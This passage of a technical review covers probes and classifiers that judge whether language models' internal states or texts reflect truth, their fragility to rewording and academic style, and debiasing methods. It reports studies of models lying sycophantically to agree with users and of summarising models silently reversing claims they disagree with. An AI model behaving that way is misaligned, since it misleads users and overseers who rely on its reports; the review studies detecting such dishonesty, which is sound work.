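A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain at each token as if choosing among ten equally likely ones. One OLMo model, whose training data is public, had higher perplexity on statements whose word sequences were rarer in that data (the correlation between perplexity and the logarithm of the sequences' frequency was −0.69).

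The researchers rewrote the statements in five ways. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the short statements:

| Rewrite | Effect on AUC | Change of register? |
|---|---|---|
| One to five typos | Fell as perplexity rose | No |
| Stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters | Fell as perplexity rose | No |
| Word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character | Fell as perplexity rose | The closest to one |
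| Machine translation into French or Spanish | Fell further, with no measurable rise in perplexity | No, a change of language |
| Negation, with the label reversed | No effect on the two probes, a drop for P(True) | No |

To summarise the losses, they plotted AUC against average perplexity and fitted a line. A more negative slope means a faster loss. For Llama-3.1-8B the slopes were:

| Method | Short statements | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
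|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Three-layer network | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

The slopes are hard to convert into a loss of AUC. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but several are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor. The slopes are safer to use for ranking methods and datasets for a single model.

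Comparing models is riskier because a flat slope can mean either that a probe is robust or that it had little accuracy to lose. For this reason, the researchers left the smallest Llama model, whose AUC started at 0.59, out of their comparison of sizes. With the three-layer network, Llama-3.1-70B had the steepest slope on the short statements (−1.53) and Gemma-3-4B the flattest (−0.07). Gemma-3-4B's linear probe had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, which would also fit a probe that never worked. With P(True), size even seemed to help on the short statements, where the slope was −0.37 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and −0.64 for the 8-billion one.

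Among the MMLU subjects, professional medicine had the steepest slope for the three-layer network (−2.25), although its questions had the lowest perplexity to begin with. The slopes for sociology (−0.57) and marketing (−0.79) were much shallower. This is a concern for anyone who wants to judge medical claims, though the steep slope may partly reflect the length of the medical questions. Other subjects with very long questions, such as history, also declined sharply, while shorter questions on clinical knowledge and nutrition had slopes of only −0.93 and −0.92.

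The researchers refitted both probes on each rewritten dataset, so the losses don't come from applying an old probe to new text. They conclude that the model's knowledge itself is brittle, which is plausible, but there are other explanations. They chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the rewrites, though true and false rewrites might have been easier to separate at another layer. Some rewrites may also have damaged the meaning, since a typo can change a name and a machine translation can be wrong. Human readers could have shown how many rewrites were still clear.

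A faithful academic rewrite has no typos or odd word order, and it may resemble pretraining text more closely than a casual sentence does. If perplexity determines how well probes work, they could separate true claims from false ones better in academic wording. This remains a guess, because the translations show that perplexity isn't the only factor.

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, reports a much more dramatic failure. For each of five open models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. A linear probe then learned to tell the activations of the two copies apart. Its AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model, but it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions:

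| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.587 | 0.593 | 0.579 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.552 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.529 | 0.530 | 0.524 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.553 | 0.562 | 0.544 |

(The fifth model, Gemma-2-2B, scored between 0.55 and 0.57 in three separate runs.)

Two results cast doubt on Zolfaghari's conclusion that the direction depends on the phrasing of the training questions. The same probes reached AUCs from 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, whose exam questions differ far more from the training questions than the paraphrases do. The kind of paraphrase also made almost no difference, whereas if phrasing mattered, one would expect a few synonyms to do less harm than a new sentence structure.

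A flaw that Zolfaghari acknowledges could explain both oddities. The original computing environment was lost, so the paraphrase test may have used copies of the models fine-tuned with different settings. Fine-tuning itself leaves traces that a probe can detect. In a control experiment, a probe had an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 at telling apart two copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. A probe that had partly learned the traces in the original copies could fail on new copies even if the questions stayed the same. Testing them on the 106 questions in their original wording would have shown whether the new copies were the cause.

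The experiment is therefore weak evidence that paraphrasing makes truth probes fail. It also tested which copy of a model produced the activations, not whether one model could distinguish true claims from false ones, and the paraphrases weren't academic. Its control is still useful because it shows that an AUC of 1.0 can come from something unrelated to truth.

### Transfer to other forms and other kinds of truth

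Bao and colleagues tested transfer directly by training probes on one form of statement and applying them to another. In their first test, they trained probes on affirmative statements and applied them to negated ones in six topics. They counted an AUC above 0.5 as success, which is a very low bar.

| Model | Topics where the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
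| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues found that more capable models did better, and that in those models it hardly mattered which of the four kinds of probe they used. They therefore blame the failures on the weaker models, not on the probes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the steep slope that Haller and colleagues found for their largest Llama model, since grammatical sentences with "not" are a much milder change than stray punctuation.

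With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well on "or" in three of the topics. They also transferred to MMLU and to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, and having three wrong examples out of five made little difference on MMLU. These probes generally beat probes trained on MMLU itself.

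When the researchers used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, the practical benefit was modest. Without the filter, 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. Out of every 100 answers, it therefore accepted about 51 of the 55 correct ones and 29 of the 45 wrong ones. This false acceptance rate of about 65%, which the paper doesn't report, would be far too high for checking medical claims. A stricter cut-off would lower the rate but would also reject more correct answers.

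Probes do worse when the reason for a falsehood changes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. With Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

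The probes did no better when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person. In that dataset the researchers counted *true* statements as lies, because those statements broke the user's expectation. A probe trained on it scored 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance, as expected from training labels that reversed literal truth.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. The researchers conclude that the activations contain both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of truth may pick up a mixture of the two. To find the specialised directions, they removed the general ones from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. Each new probe did well on the kind of truth it was trained on but performed close to chance on the others.

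Whether one probe transfers to another's data depends on the angle between their weight vectors, but the ordinary angle is a poor guide. It counts thousands of dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much it varies in the test data:

similarity = **a**ᵀΣ**b** / √(**a**ᵀΣ**a** × **b**ᵀΣ**b**)

Here **a** and **b** are the two weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Researchers could train one probe on plain claims and another on academic ones, then use this measure to check whether the two had learned similar directions.

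The success of joint training is limited as evidence, partly because the joint probe had seen examples from every dataset on which the researchers tested it. They suggest that its direction may combine several specialised ones. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B by shifting its activations along most of the specialised directions, the model favoured correct answers slightly more, but shifting them along the general direction had the opposite effect. A direction can therefore predict truth well without being what the model uses to answer. The researchers also warn that no collection of training data can guarantee coverage of a new kind of lie. An unfamiliar writing style could cause the same problem.

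### Missing knowledge or the wrong feature?

A probe that fails on reworded claims may have learned a feature of the original wording, or the model may no longer recognise the fact. Refitting the probe on the new wording can distinguish these explanations. For academic style, the experiment would train one probe on plain claims and test it on academic ones, then train and test a second on separate sets of academic claims. Asking the model about the academic versions also helps.

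| Plain probe on academic claims | Refitted probe | Model's own answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Correct | The probe still separates true from false. |
| Fails | Works | Correct | The information is there, and the first probe learned the wrong feature or too narrow a one. |
| Fails | Fails | Correct | The model can use the fact, but this kind of probe can't read it at this layer. |
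| Fails | Fails | Wrong | The model probably can't retrieve the fact from this wording. |

As in the audit of wording, all versions of a claim must go together into either the training data or the test data. True and false claims must also be equally common in each register.

Negation seems to belong in the second row. The original probes often fail on negated statements, but refitted probes did as well as before in Haller's experiment. Sycophantic lying belongs there too, because probes trained on sycophantic lies could detect them. In both cases the information was present in the activations, but the original probe missed it.

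Typos, punctuation and translation are closer to the last row, because the refitted probes and P(True) both got worse. Haller and colleagues also found that the losses were about as steep on exam questions that the model had answered correctly. But the model had answered those questions in their original wording, so its correct answers show that it knew the facts, but not that it could still retrieve them after the rewrite.

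A probe can pass all these tests and still accept false claims because they sound academic. The AUC within one register doesn't change if the probe is simply more lenient towards that register, like the classifier in the matched-pair example. Suppose that truth raises a probe's score by 4 points and academic wording raises it by 3, with the cut-off at zero (the numbers are invented):

| | Plain | Academic |
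|---|---|---|
| True | +2 | +5 |
| False | −2 | +1 |

The probe accepts every false claim in academic wording and none in plain wording, but a test of transfer would not detect this because the AUC is 1.0 in both registers. Bao, Haller, Ying, Zolfaghari and their colleagues don't report false acceptance rates for academic and plain wording, so their results don't show how much academic style raises a truth probe's score.

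## Training a classifier that does not rely on style

Suppose a builder trains a truth classifier on the two-by-two grid of style and truth, with 450 true academic texts, 50 true plain ones, 50 false academic ones and 450 false plain ones. Ordinary training on these texts rewards the classifier for relying on style. Deleting texts until the cells are equal, a crude form of pruning, would leave only 200 of the 1,000. The builder can instead write more texts of the rare kinds, give the existing rare ones more weight, or train the classifier alongside a model given only style information. Naming truth as the target in the prompt takes almost no work and can also help a fine-tuned classifier, though it hardly affects probes.

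### Writing the missing texts

Adding 400 true plain texts and 400 false academic ones brings every cell of the grid to 450 texts, so style alone no longer predicts the label. Rewriting a false plain text in an academic style produces a false academic one, as does changing a fact in a true academic text, for instance by replacing scurvy with rickets.

The second approach is counterfactual augmentation. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried it on film reviews, where the label records the reviewer's opinion, not whether the review is true. They paid crowd workers to reverse each review's sentiment without making unnecessary changes. In the original reviews, "romantic" was associated with praise and "horror" with criticism. The workers had no reason to edit such words, so when the original and revised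 reviews were combined, the words appeared equally often with both labels and no longer predicted sentiment.

The researchers compared BERT trained on 1,700 original reviews and their 1,700 revisions with BERT trained on 3,400 originals. The mixed training set lowered accuracy on original reviews from 90.2% to 88.5% and raised it on revised ones from 86.1% to 95.1%. It also raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. These gains are more convincing than the gain on revised reviews because nobody had edited these texts.

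Workers spent about five minutes on each review and earned 65 cents per revision. At that rate, 800 new texts for the grid would cost $520, not including checking. A language model can now write them for much less, but someone who knows medicine still has to check any medical claims.

Edits that are too uniform can also mislead the classifier. FEVER's writers often made claims false by adding a negation, so "did not" became a cue that a claim was false. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes a related point with a mathematical model of data in which several features determine the label but the edits change only a few of them. This can easily happen if workers rely on simple patterns. For example, if every false academic text came from swapping one disease for another, a classifier might learn to check disease names and neglect doses, dates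 and causes.

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) applies this principle to classifiers that read evidence. Its dataset, VitaminC, is based largely on Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. One edit to an article on spaying replaced a statement that spayed animals tend to gain weight with a statement that this is a superstition, so the old sentence supports the claim "Spayed animals gain weight" and the new one refutes it. Annotators examined about 305,000 revised sentences, found a factual change in 35% of them, and wrote claims for these. With further pairs based on FEVER, the dataset has over 400,000 pairs of claim and evidence.

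The researchers trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on FEVER with and without VitaminC. These are the results for the larger of two versions, in percent:

| Test | FEVER only | FEVER and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FEVER claims | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| Symmetric test, where the claim gives nothing away | 87.1 | 94.8 |
| Claims written to fool FEVER models | 72.6 | 80.9 |
| Verdict changes when the evidence does | 64.6 | 90.9 |

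With the total fixed at 100,000 examples, a larger share of VitaminC still improved results on the symmetric test and on the claims written to fool models, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more data. But the method works because the same claim can be right with one piece of evidence and wrong with another. A classifier that sees only the claim can't train on such pairs, since each claim has just one truth value. The closest equivalent for such a classifier is a pair of academic sentences that differ in one fact.

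### Checking what the rewriting did

Namjoo and colleagues point out that after a text is rewritten, someone must verify its truth label again. Wan and colleagues had people check whether Llama 3's restyled texts had kept their authenticity, and the average accuracy was 91.2%. If that means 8.8% of the rewrites went wrong, about 35 of the 400 new false academic texts would have doubtful labels.

These errors may not cancel out. When a language model rewrites a false claim to sound academic, it will sometimes add "may", which can make the claim true while its label is still "false". A classifier trained on enough of these mislabeled claims will learn to reject cautious scientific prose. The blind check from the matched-pair test would catch them.

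A rewriting model can also leave its own trace in the text. In Kaushik's study, BERT could tell original film reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This did little harm because half of the revised reviews were positive and half negative. Those revisions came from hundreds of people, and a single language model would probably leave a more consistent trace.

Filling the grid with machine-written texts could give a classifier a more accurate shortcut than style alone. Suppose one model writes all 800 missing texts. Every machine-written academic text is then false, and every machine-written plain text is true. A classifier that recognizes machine-written text could label original academic texts true and original plain texts false, then reverse those labels for machine-written texts. It would be right about 900 of the 1,000 originals and all 800 machine-written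 texts, which is 94% of the total, without judging any claims. The style-only rule scored 90% on the original data.

To avoid this, the builder can have the model write an academic and a plain version of each of the 1,000 texts and train the classifier on these 2,000 versions. Each cell then contains 500 texts, all machine-written. The classifier is less likely to fail on human writing if the builder uses several models and keeps some texts by people in every cell.

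Traces of the original style may remain even after rewriting. Most of the false academic versions were originally plain, while most of the true ones were already academic. A good test is to train a separate classifier to predict each text's original style from its rewritten version. If it does much better than chance, the rewrites still contain a cue to the label.

### Giving rare texts more weight

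Reweighting needs no new texts, but somebody has to label the style of every training text. The weight that removes the correlation is

weight = P(style) × P(label) / P(style and label)

which compares how common a combination would be if style and truth were unrelated with how common it is.

| Cell | Texts | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, academic | 450 | 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |
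| True, plain | 50 | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| False, academic | 50 | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| False, plain | 450 | 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |

The style-only rule now scores 50% on the weighted data. Group-balanced sampling, which draws equally often from each cell during training, has the same effect on average.

Each rare text now counts nine times as much as a common one, so an odd or mislabelled rare text distorts the training nine times as much. The 1,000 texts are roughly equivalent to 360 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Weighting cannot fill an empty cell, so if there is one, somebody has to write the missing texts.

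Schuster and colleagues used a version of reweighting on FEVER that needs no style labels. For each phrase, they calculated the weighted share of its claims that had each label, and took the largest of these shares as the phrase's bias. They then looked for extra weights α that minimise

Σ (bias of each phrase) + λ‖α‖

where the last term keeps the weights from growing too large. Before reweighting, 83% of the claims with "did not" had the label "refuted". Afterwards the figure was 35%, close to the third expected with three labels. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the researchers' newly written pairs and fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on FEVER's own claims. This is a modest gain for such thorough balancing, perhaps because BERT could also use cues that no short phrase captures.

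Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) doesn't fix the weights in advance. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of (1/n_g) × Σ loss(θ, text i), summed over the texts i in group g

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and n_g for the number of texts in the group. Compare the style-only rule with a classifier that makes 20% errors in every cell. Ordinary training prefers the style-only rule, whose average error is 10%. Group DRO prefers the other classifier, because the style-only rule's worst-group error is 100%.

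Sagawa et al. (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that training a large network to minimise its loss on the worst group fails without further changes. Such a network can memorise every training example, so its training loss is close to zero even in the worst group, and the errors appear only on new examples. Adding a strong penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high. The language task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it's uncertain how much a truth classifier would gain.

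The builder needs held-out texts from every cell of the grid to choose the penalty or the stopping point. Setting aside a fifth of the grid provides only 10 false academic texts, so each mistake changes that group's error rate by 10 percentage points. If the builder can collect more texts, they should probably go into the held-out set.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on style may still extract information about truth in its earlier layers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, 2022) uses this information by freezing every layer except the last after ordinary training, then refitting the last layer on a small dataset without the spurious correlation. The new last layer is a logistic regression on the features the network has already learned (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious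 Correlations?*, 2023). For large image models, the retraining took minutes on a single graphics processor.

The builder could train on most of the texts in the grid and keep a few dozen from each cell for the last step. This takes little work, so it is worth trying before any remedy that takes more.

The geometry used earlier shows why balanced data help a simple probe on a frozen language model. Let **s** be the shift in activations when a text changes from plain to academic, and **t** the shift when it changes from false to true. On the unbalanced grid, 90% of the true texts and 10% of the false ones are academic, so the centres of the two classes differ by **t** + 0.8**s**. A probe that scores texts along this difference favours academic ones. If all four combinations of style and truth are equally common, the centres differ by **t** alone. Academic wording then changes the score by **s**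 · **t**, so style still has some effect unless the two shifts are at right angles.

*Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) notes that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, which then can't use them. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky therefore retrain on selected features from all layers, and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. A builder can check for this loss by comparing last-layer and all-layer retraining on the same balanced test set. If the all-layer version does much better on false academic texts, the last layer was missing useful information.

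### Training alongside a style-only model

Another approach lets a second model take care of whatever style can predict. During training, the product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one:

p(label | text) ∝ p_main(label | text) × p_style(label | style)

After training, the builder removes the style model and uses the main model alone.

On the grid, the style model gives every academic text a 0.9 probability of being true, so when the text is false, it gives the correct label only 0.1. The main model then has to supply odds of 9 to 1 for "false" for the combined model to reach even odds, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. To make the combined model 90% sure that the text is false, the main model needs odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of almost 99%. Style can't provide such odds, so the main model has to use other features of the text.

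The training signal shows the same thing. With the usual log loss, each text pushes the main model's log-odds towards the correct label by one minus the combined probability of that label. At the start, when the main model is undecided, the academic texts push as follows:

| Academic texts | Number | Combined probability of the correct label | Push per text | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 450 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45 towards "true" |
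| False | 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 45 towards "false" |

The two totals cancel, so the main model gains nothing by learning that academic texts are usually true. Like reweighting, the method needs some counterexamples. If there were no false academic texts, the style model would predict with certainty that academic texts are true, the push from them would shrink to zero, and the main model would learn nothing from them.

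Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, tested this on FEVER with a second model that saw only the claim. They trained both models at once, but kept the second model's errors from changing any parameters that the two shared, since that would have taught the main model the shortcut. They also tried a debiased focal loss, which multiplies the main model's loss on each text by

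(1 − probability that the second model gives the correct label)²

The results, in percent, include their figures for Schuster's reweighting:

| Training of BERT | Ordinary FEVER claims | Symmetric test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.0 | 56.5 |
| Reweighted phrases | 84.6 | 61.6 |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.1 | 64.0 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 66.3 |

The product of experts did best on the symmetric test, apparently without doing worse on ordinary claims. A later paper that compares its own method with this one gives 84.5 instead of 86.5 for ordinary claims, which would mean a small loss. Even the best of these models got a third of the symmetric test wrong, compared with half for guessing.

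A truth classifier that sees no evidence needs a different second model from the one used for FEVER. In FEVER, the claim alone was not meant to determine the label, so anything a claim-only model could predict counted as a shortcut. If the claim is the classifier's whole input, a second language model reading it could use many of the same facts to predict the label, and the main model would learn to avoid using those facts. The second model should see only features that can't encode truth, such as the negation, length, formality and jargon counts from the data audit.

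### When nobody knows the cue

Most of these methods require somebody to name the cue first. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues say that without data from outside the training distribution, the builder needs to know in advance which shortcuts to avoid. Academic style is easy to name, but the data may also contain cues that nobody has thought of.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the hand-designed second model with a small, weak one trained on the same texts, on the theory that a weak model will mostly learn shortcuts. With a product of experts, BERT's accuracy on FEVER's symmetric test rose from 55.1% to 60.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary claims fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. Adding the ordinary loss brought accuracy on ordinary claims back up to 85.3% but lowered accuracy on the symmetric test to 57.9%. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*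 (2023) trains a separate weak model for each label and reports 68.1% on the symmetric test and 85.6% on ordinary claims. That is slightly above the product of experts with a known cue, so not knowing the cue isn't always a disadvantage.

The theory fits academic style, which is easier to detect than truth. However, a weak model also learns the easiest facts, and the main model may then neglect them. The builder can check for this by testing whether the classifier has become worse on very well-known claims, written in both styles.

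Asking a language model to guess the cue looks less promising, at least for images. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that do this on photographs of cars with two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. These methods did worse than a simple classifier with no debiasing, even when given the correct cues. Academic prose also combines several cues, such as jargon, long noun phrases and citations, so correcting for one could leave the others in place.

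The 2025 comparison by Wan and colleagues is more directly relevant because it covers misinformation. It included three detectors with built-in methods for reducing bias, CMTR, DISC and CATCH. When tone was the misleading cue, they scored only 10.8%, 9.0% and 14.9%, against 8.8% for the ordinary BERT detector. After a language model paraphrased every text, which weakened the cue, CMTR reached 62.6% and CATCH 62.9%, against 58.6% for BERT, but DISC reached only 55.3%.

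This doesn't test reweighting or the product of experts. CMTR comes from work on summarising news and DISC from work on graphs. But the training data had few or no counterexamples, which would have made the methods in this section less effective too.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) compares many debiasing methods and tests whether a model trained to imitate a debiased model also resists shortcuts. Builders often make a smaller classifier this way, and they should repeat the matched-pair test on it. The study measures vulnerability to shortcuts by the "spurious gap", the difference between performance on familiar data and on data where the shortcut fails. For the FEVER models above, this gap was 29.5 points with ordinary training and 20.2 with the product of experts.

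The gap can also shrink because the classifier does worse on ordinary claims. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, the gap fell from 30.5 to 22.0 points, and 3.6 of those 8.5 points came from this decline. It's better to report both scores than only the difference.

Tests built around known cues will not reveal unknown ones. The most useful check is to test the classifier on texts from sources not used in training, and to score each combination of style and truth separately. A classifier that passes the matched-pair test but does badly on these texts has probably learned some other shortcut.

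### Lower accuracy and over-correction

Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on familiar data even when it works as intended. Suppose a classifier can judge 80% of texts correctly from their content, whatever their style, while style alone gives the right answer for 90% of the training data. When the two disagree, style is more likely to be right, so the most accurate classifier on the training data ignores content and scores 90%. A classifier that ignores style scores 80%. In the new setting, where half of the texts in each class are academic in style, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's stays at 80%.

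Someone who tests only on a random held-out portion of the training data would reject the better classifier. This ordinary test set still shows how much the remedy reduces accuracy, but a balanced test set is needed as well. Namjoo and colleagues note that debiasing during training doesn't repair a biased test set.

A classifier can also be over-corrected, so that it treats academic style as evidence that a text is false. This can happen when a builder adds false academic texts without adding true ones. Similarly, news detectors whose training data contained machine-written text only in fake articles rejected real news that a machine had paraphrased. The loss function can also cause over-correction. If a style model gives each academic text a 90% probability of being true, the debiased focal loss gives each true one a weight of 0.1² = 0.01 and each false one 0.9² = 0.81. The 450 true texts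 then have a total weight of 4.5 and the 50 false ones 40.5, so academic style now predicts "false" as strongly as it used to predict "true". An exponent of 1 instead of 2 would give both groups a total weight of 45.

False claims alone can't reveal over-correction. Suppose that retraining changes the results of the classifier from the matched-pair example as follows (the last column is invented):

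| | Plain | Academic, before | Academic, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80% | 92% | 66% |
| False claims accepted | 12% | 30% | 5% |
| d′ (sensitivity) | 2.02 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| c (strictness) | 0.17 | −0.44 | 0.62 |

Despite the drop from 30% to 5%, the classifier is no better than before at telling true academic claims from false ones. It was too lenient towards academic wording and is now too strict, rejecting a third of the true claims. This strictness is visible only in the pairs of true claims. Group DRO offers some protection against it during training, because true academic texts are one of its groups, and rejecting them raises that group's loss.

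A more drastic way to prevent reliance on style is to delete all information about it from the classifier's internal features. This risks removing something the classifier needs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues criticise an earlier method for this reason, since it made a model worse on examples that were supposed to be less biased. A classifier that judges truth, for instance, needs to detect hedges such as "may" to distinguish a claim that something causes arthritis from a claim that it might.

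*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues for removing the correlation and keeping the feature. Its method, GRASP, first fine-tunes a language model as usual and finds the unwanted feature in the resulting weight changes, without anyone naming it. It then fine-tunes again while preventing the model from relying on that feature more than it did after pretraining. The experiments covered insecure code, bad medical advice and political slant, so whether GRASP works for academic style is an open question. It would also leave in place any trust in scholarly wording that the model acquired in pretraining.

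If style helps predict truth in the setting where the classifier will be used, the builder can add it back explicitly. In theory, the main model from a product of experts gives the odds that a text is true based on everything except style. The builder can multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio for academic wording, measured on recent texts from that setting, so that style counts only as much as it currently predicts truth. If that relationship changes, the builder can update the ratio instead of retraining the classifier.

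## Reducing the effect of style when a claim is judged

A developer who can use a language model only through a company's API, or who is given a finished detector, can't retrain it. They can still change the wording of the input, the evidence supplied and the instructions that come with the claim. Someone with access to a model's activations can also try to remove information about style from them.

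### Restating the claim in plain words

If every claim is rewritten in the same style before it is classified, differences in style can't affect which claims are accepted. In the matched-pair example, the classifier accepted 30% of false claims in academic wording and 12% in plain wording. If every claim were first rewritten in plain wording without changing its meaning, the classifier would accept 12% of false claims in both groups. It would also accept only 80% of the true academic claims instead of 92%, because rewriting makes the classifier less lenient towards academic claims without giving it any more information about whether they are true.

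Fact-checkers already use something similar to tidy up social media posts. *From Chaos to Clarity* (2023) introduced the task as "claim normalization", with a collection of over 6,000 posts and their normalized claims. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) describes a 2025 competition that extended it to 20 languages. The organisers scored entries with METEOR, which mainly measures how many words a claim shares with a reference version. Dropping a "not" may barely lower the score, so a good score doesn't show that the claims kept their truth values.

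Claimify, a method by Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, splits the work into three steps, each done by a language model. Suppose the input is this invented passage:

> Habitually cracking your knuckles causes arthritis of the hand, which often goes unnoticed for years.

1. Selection removes whatever nobody could verify, so the first sentence goes.
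2. Disambiguation deals with "it", which could mean the cracking or the arthritis. If readers would probably agree on the arthritis, the model writes that in. If they wouldn't, it drops the whole sentence.
3. Decomposition produces two claims: that habitual cracking of these joints results in arthritis of the hand, and that arthritis of the hand [caused by cracking the joints] often goes unnoticed for years. The brackets mark information that the model inferred from the context.

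To remove the style, the developer has to add a fourth step that rewrites each claim in plain language before the classifier judges it. The first claim becomes "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you get arthritis in your hands". The second claim needs the context in brackets, because without it the claim is about arthritis in general and could well be true.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify and three other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Depending on the method, 89% to 99% of the extracted claims followed from the source, with Claimify at 99%. A language model made these judgments, which matched the researchers' on 75 of 80 claims. Omissions were more common. Claimify's claims covered 88% of the verifiable information, while VeriScore's followed from the source just as often but covered only 56%. The missing claims may be the false ones, as *A Closer Look at Claim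 Decomposition* (2024) points out, so a system should report them as unchecked.

The researchers also restored the missing context to each claim and searched the web for evidence again. For Claimify, this changed the verdict on 11.5% of claims with one search engine and 12.5% with another. In more than half of these cases, the evidence supported the short claim but not the full one, so checking only the short claim could lead to false acceptance.

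Splitting claims into parts isn't always worthwhile. *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain in accuracy, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps if each part has its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable, but can make results worse otherwise. However, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a system often accepted statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. It seems best to split long sentences and leave a claim like the one about knuckles whole.

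### When the rewriting model changes the claim

Even careful pipelines sometimes change a claim's meaning. In a manual check of 120 passages from answers about veterinary medicine, *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of the decompositions, including 5 that slightly changed the claim.

Scientific claims are especially easy to distort because they depend so much on their conditions. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity ("75% of patients"), changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26–73% of cases. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broader conclusion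 by 76%, but asking the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds.

Restating a single claim may be safer than summarizing, because a summary has to leave things out. But a restatement can also easily lose a hedge. A true claim that something *may* cause arthritis becomes false without the "may", and when the classifier correctly rejects the new wording, it gives the wrong verdict on the original claim.

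A more dangerous error is a silent correction, which turns a false claim into a true one. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair used the same template, written in an institutional style, to present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agreed with what models believe and the other contradicted it. The researchers asked models to summarize the documents and had another language model check whether each summary reported the claim faithfully.

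Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. On safety topics such as health misinformation, one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, reported the opposite of the source in 46.9% of cases without any sign of the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in only 1.3% of cases but refused in 46.6%, which a pipeline can at least detect. Asking for a nearly word-for-word extract didn't solve the problem, since Claude Sonnet's gap in faithfulness was then 45.4 points.

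Scientific wording may make silent corrections more likely. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed the claim, and most of the unfaithful responses softened it. The researchers attribute this to the posts' less forceful language, though the posts also made different claims than the documents did.

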